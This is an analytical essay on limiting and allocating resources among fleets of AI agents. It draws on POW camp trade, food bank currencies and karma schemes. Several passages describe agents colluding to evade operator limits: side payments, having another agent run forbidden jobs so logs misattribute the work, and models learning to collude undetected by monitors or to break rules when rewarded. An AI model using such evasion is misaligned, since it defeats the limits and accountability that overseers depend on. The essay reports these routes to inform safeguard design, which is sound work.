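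Idowu and colleagues also consider it extremely difficult to determine which agent, or which part of its training, caused a collusive outcome. This matters less for a simple trade, because deterrence depends only on the total fine, so the designer doesn't have to work out who proposed the deal. But a fair penalty still requires some evidence that B knew the work was forbidden, since A may have misled it.

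### Training agents to refuse

An agent that reliably obeyed the ban would refuse side payments, favours and proxy use, including work that would leave no suspicious record. Nobody seems to have published a test of training agents to obey such a ban. Claude Opus 5.5 refused thirty times to fix prices, which suggests that a model can consistently turn down profitable collusion, although other models' refusals have depended on how the offer was worded.

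Instructions are easier to change than training but may not be as reliable. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But Cahyono describes another study, set in simulated markets, in which a rule in the prompt was unreliable and an enforced rule worked. In Cahyono's own experiment, pairs that never received a reward did not collude in ten episodes, but the same models learned to break the rule when they were rewarded for it. A short test in which agents have nothing to gain from a trade would therefore be little help in predicting how they would behave after months of work with tight allowances.

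Developers could penalise collusion during training. In an experiment described by Idowu and colleagues, collusion among simple pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty for charging above the market average increased. A language model might instead learn to collude in ways a monitor doesn't detect. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. Developers would also have to check that a trained agent still helps others when its principal wants it to.

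Training agents to refuse has to be very reliable if an agent can ask many others for help. If A asks 50 agents that each refuse independently 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one agrees is about 40 per cent. If they each refuse 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Agents that run on the same model are less independent, so they may all refuse a request or all accept it.

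Less reliable training could still disrupt favour trading among strangers in a large fleet, but it would do much less to stop two willing agents that already know each other.

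## Would it be better to let agents trade?

Agents A and B could gain 70 by moving B's ten units to A. Under a ban on transfers, only pairs that break the ban get this gain. In a fleet with a hundred such pairs, if twenty trade illegally, they gain 1,400 in total and the other eighty miss out on 5,600. Legal trade would let every pair gain, and the ledger would show where the units had gone. But it would also undo some of the limits that the designer had reasons to set.

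### Equal rations in a prison camp

*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes the camps in Italy and Germany where Radford was a prisoner during the Second World War. They normally held 1,200 to 2,500 people each. Everyone received much the same rations and Red Cross food parcels, usually with 25 or 50 cigarettes a week, and could trade nearly all of it. A non-smoker might swap his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate. At first the prisoners gave each other things out of goodwill, but they soon decided trading was fairer, since they had equal supplies. Within about a month they were quoting prices in cigarettes. The permanent camps had notice boards for offers, and those in Germany also had a non-profit shop.

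Radford reports that almost everyone traded and appreciated being able to, though he doesn't try to measure the total gain. Some people did much better than others. According to one story, a padre set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete food parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. He could do this because prices varied from hut to hut and few people knew them all. Another prisoner, who spoke Urdu, bought meat from the Sikhs and sold them butter and jam, until others entered the trade and the price difference shrank.

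Nobody in Radford's account built a lasting fortune from an equal start. One trader began with about 50 cigarettes, bought rations on issue days and sold them when they became scarce. He smoked his profits, so his capital never grew, and he went out of business after the price of treacle fell. An AI agent could reinvest its profits. At a profit of 2 per cent a day, its holdings would grow sevenfold in 100 days, although competitors would probably reduce its profits long before then.

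The camp did forbid some trade. It banned the sale of German rations after several heavy smokers sold their food and became malnourished, because they were using up the hospital's small reserve of food. The smokers and their buyers had agreed to these trades, but the trades left less food for other patients.

### Food banks with their own currency

Until 2005 the American charity Feeding America offered donated food to whichever regional food bank was first in a queue. It treated all pounds of food as equal and knew little about what each food bank already had. It once offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which had a warehouse full of them. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the system that replaced the queue, which Prendergast helped design.

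Feeding America gave the food banks an internal currency called shares, roughly in proportion to the number of poor people in their areas. They use shares to bid for about 50 truckloads of food a day. Each night, Feeding America divides the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Nobody can exchange shares for dollars, so a food bank that is good at raising money has no advantage. A food bank can also auction food it already has and keep the winning bid. These auctions added about 12 million pounds of food a year to the system.

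The bids showed how much the food banks' needs differed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks had more produce than they could use. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the switch to bidding raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million because food banks chose loads closer to home. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones. The old queue was crude, so a better one would have captured some of the gain, but Prendergast thinks it would have fallen far short of bidding.

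Many food bank directors feared that a market would favour stronger food banks, and Feeding America added several protections. Sealed bids stopped large food banks from having someone wait to bid at the last moment. Small ones could borrow shares, and two or more could bid for a truckload together. A committee could hear complaints of unfairness, but nobody made one.

Prendergast attributes the success partly to the constant supply of food and partly to food banks' expectation that they will exist indefinitely. A food bank that finds nothing it wants today can save its shares for tomorrow. A computing cluster also has new capacity every day, but an agent that runs for only an hour has no reason to save unless its principal keeps the balance for the next agent.

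The designer of a currency also has to decide how much of it to issue. Kash and colleagues describe a group of parents in Washington who paid each other for babysitting with coupons. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, so nobody could earn any. The group then issued so many that hardly anyone wanted to babysit. Radford's camps had similar trouble whenever cigarettes ran out or arrived in bulk. Feeding America avoids these problems by increasing the supply of shares in line with the supply of food.

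### An equal currency for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar currency for agents, based on an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined. In it, shipwrecked people divide an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. The auction succeeds if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover shells to their own, a condition called the "envy test".

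Suppose A and B each have 100 credits to bid for ten daytime hours and ten night-time hours on a processor. The table shows what the hours are worth to each.

| | One daytime hour | One night-time hour | Total from five of each | Total after the auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 3 | 60 | 90 |
| Agent B | 4 | 6 | 50 | 60 |

At a price of 10 credits an hour, A buys all the daytime hours and B buys all the night-time hours. Both do better than with an equal split. A would get only 30 from B's hours, and B would get 40 from A's, so neither would prefer the other's hours.

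The envy test compares only what the agents bought, so it misses differences in what they can do with it. If agent A needs four hours for a job that takes agent B eight, B's user may not want to swap hours with A's user but would gladly swap agents. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets may not cancel out such differences. They also warn of a feedback loop in which people with better agents make more money and spend it on still better ones. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other arrangement.

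Tomašev and colleagues don't think the currency can be completely separate from ordinary money. Agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money, so regulators would have to control the exchange between the two. The easier that exchange is, the less the equal start protects people who have little money.

Machine-learning researchers had already found that transferring rewards can help software agents cooperate. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lupu and Precup let learning agents give each other rewards, which helped them manage a shared resource. In the same year, Yang and colleagues trained agents to reward one another for useful behaviour. In Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, one agent learned to collect the apples and reward another for cleaning. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell then let agents sign binding contracts in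 *Get It in Writing* (2022). They proved that rational play leads to the highest possible total reward if agents can see everything that happens and have enough kinds of contract to choose from. Willis and colleagues later worked out the minimum reward agents need to pass on to make cooperation worthwhile. More recent experiments, such as *AI Agent Economics*, have also let language-model agents transfer resources.

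The earlier studies measured success mainly by the agents' total reward. A designer who limits each agent for safety is not trying to maximise that total. Contracts that work this well would also help agents get round the limit.

### When equal rations do better than prices

A market gives more to people who need more, but also to people who have more money. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, works out which effect is larger. He considers goods such as basic food, medical care and legal aid, which a society may want to distribute by need whatever else it does. In his model, a person's ideal share is what they would buy if everyone had the same income.

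The table applies the model to four users who have 40 units between them. A user's need raises or lowers their ideal share by 2 units, and their wealth raises or lowers the amount they buy by 3 units.

| User | Ideal share | Equal ration | Bought at the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need, poor | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Low need, rich | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| High need, poor | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| High need, rich | 12 | 10 | 15 |

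The ration differs from every user's ideal share by 2, and the market differs from it by 3. Weitzman measures the error by the average squared difference, which is 4 for the ration and 9 for the market, so the ration is better here. If need changed the ideal share by 4 instead of 2, the ration's error would rise to 16 while the market's stayed at 9, so the market would be better.

In general, the market's advantage over rationing is

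V(need) − V(wealth),

where V(need) is the variance in what people would buy if they were equally rich, and V(wealth) is the variance that differences in wealth add. If need and wealth are unrelated, as Weitzman assumes, prices do better when need accounts for more than half of the total variance in what people buy. His formula also relies on a simple, linear model of demand.

Weitzman accepts that people who buy or sell ration tickets on a legal "white market" are better off by their own judgement, but this doesn't mean the good reaches those who need it most. The same doubt applies to the gain of 70 in the running example. If A values a unit at 9 because its job is urgent, moving the unit to A meets a greater need. But if A values it that highly only because its principal is rich, B's principal may need the unit more.

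Giving agents equal budgets in a separate currency removes most of this objection, because V(wealth) is then close to zero. So Weitzman's argument is much stronger against selling compute for dollars than against an auction like Dworkin's. Differences in ability would still matter, because an agent that trades well ends up with more to spend.

### Limits that lose their purpose when sold

If an operator limits processor time so that no agent has enough to train a dangerous model, making an agent pay for extra hours adds no safety. The payment goes to the agents that sell their hours, not to the people the model puts at risk. The camp's ban on selling German rations had a similar justification, though its stakes were much lower.

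A designer can still allow trade below a ceiling. If A has ten units and nobody may use more than 15, A can legally buy five from B, and together they gain 35. Moving B's other five units illegally would gain them another 35. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the joint fine needed to deter that illegal trade is 700, compared with 1,400 for all ten units under a complete ban. The ceiling has to apply to what A uses, and the meter has to count work that B does for A. Otherwise A could buy five units and have B run the rest of its jobs.

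Feeding America limits saving by giving no more shares to any food bank that has accumulated 200,000, but a food bank can still spend a large balance at once. A designer who is worried about danger needs to limit how much an agent uses at one time, even if it has saved for months.

### Credits that agents can spend but not give away

Karma schemes let users save credits for when they need them most, but not sell them for money. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple version, in which a fast motorway lane has room for half the drivers. On any day, each driver has an even chance of being in a hurry. If a fast trip is worth 9 to a driver in a hurry and 2 to anyone else, admitting drivers at random gives each an average gain of 5.5 over two days.

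Elokda and colleagues instead give every driver one token, good for one fast trip on either day. Those in a hurry on the first day use theirs, and the others get the lane on the second. The average gain rises to 7.25, out of a possible 9, and every driver still gets exactly one fast trip. In this example, a fast trip is worth more than three times as much to a driver in a hurry as to one who isn't. Whenever that is true, drivers do best on the first day by using the token only if they are in a hurry, whatever the others do.

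In a full karma economy, drivers bid karma every day, the winners give up karma, and the system redistributes it among all the drivers that night. Feeding America's shares work similarly. Elokda and colleagues prefer karma to tolls partly because the public has often resisted paying money for roads. The economist William Vickrey conceived of congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan introduced it only in 2025, at $9 instead of the $15 first planned. *CARMA* (2022) reports that karma is fairer than tolls or tradable credits when incomes differ, but harder to set up and less intuitive for commuters. The difficulty of bidding should matter less for AI agents.

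Saving removes some of the reasons to collude. If A and B are busy in alternate weeks, each can save its credits in the quiet week and buy 20 units in the busy one, without making a deal. But saving doesn't help if A is always busier than B. With a single resource and equal rights, karma gives every user the same share in the long run, so B's credits remain worth more to A than to B.

B may find it hard to pass its credits to A, depending on where the payments go. In *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), agents can use credits only to bid, and no other agent receives the winner's payment. On the motorway, if B overpays by 100 credits and the system shares them among 1,000 drivers, A gets a tenth of a credit. Schemes in which users pay each other directly are easier to exploit. At Feeding America, one food bank could in principle send shares to another by bidding far too much for a worthless load.

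No rule about credits stops B from winning an hour with its own credits and running A's job in it. B can also stay out of an auction that A wants to win, and A can do the same for B later. Karma reduces the gain from collusion between agents whose needs vary over time, but it does not stop them from colluding in these ways.

A designer might settle for protecting everyone else from the colluders. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) shows how to do this without payments. In one example, three agents compete for a single good in every round, and its value to the first agent is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 14. If the agents simply took turns, the first would gain 8 on average every third round, or about 2.67 a round. Csóka's rules guarantee it close to 3.67 a round in the long run, even if the other two conspire to harm it.

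The agents first report how much their needs tend to vary, then report their actual need in each round. The rules give the good to the agent with the highest weighted report and keep a running total of the losses each agent's reports cause the others. An agent whose total exceeds the limit loses access for the remaining rounds. The guarantee takes a long time to become useful because the rules have to allow for some bad luck. In this example, the first agent is guaranteed nothing until about round 250, 74 per cent of the long-run level after 10,000 rounds, and 96 per cent after a million. An agent that makes many small requests might take part in that many rounds, but one that runs a few large jobs would not. The rules also don't stop the two conspirators from sharing what they win.

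### A test by purpose

To decide whether to allow trade, a designer can ask whether a transfer would still do harm if both agents and both principals were happy with it. The table applies this test to the reasons for a ban.

| Reason for the ban | Would legal trade serve as well? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity among users | Usually | Equal budgets and some protection for weaker agents |
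| Making sure that each user receives the resource | No | – |
| Limiting how much one agent gathers | Only below a ceiling | A meter that counts work done by others |
| Limiting dangerous or irreversible actions | No | – |
| Knowing which agent did what | Yes, often better | A record of each transfer |
| Keeping outside money out | Only in a separate currency | Controls on side payments |

Fairness appears twice because equal shares can have two purposes. A university might give students 100 credits each so that they all have the same opportunities, in which case a student who sells some for a later place in the queue has used that opportunity. But if the credits are meant to ensure that every student can finish the coursework, a student who sells them all has defeated the purpose. Elokda and colleagues raise a similar worry about combining karma for heating and transport. In theory everyone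 gains, but poorer households might damage their health by accepting cold homes in return for faster journeys.

Allowing trade helps with accountability because agent A can buy a unit of a resource and run a job under its own name. If trade is banned but agents can evade the ban, A has a reason to have agent B run the job instead, and the log then records the work as B's. This applies to interchangeable units such as compute, but not to credentials, because letting agents sell those would make it harder to tell who had done what.

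Money is harder to keep out, since A's principal could pay B's principal in dollars to sell units at a low price in the official currency. An exchange that chooses the buyer, like the lottery for returned tickets, would prevent most such deals. It would work less well with only a few agents, because A would have a good chance of being chosen.

When a resource has more than one purpose, the designer can divide the allowance. If each agent needs six units for essential work, those six could be non-transferable and the other four tradable. A could then buy four units from B, for a gain of 28, and B would still have the six it needs.
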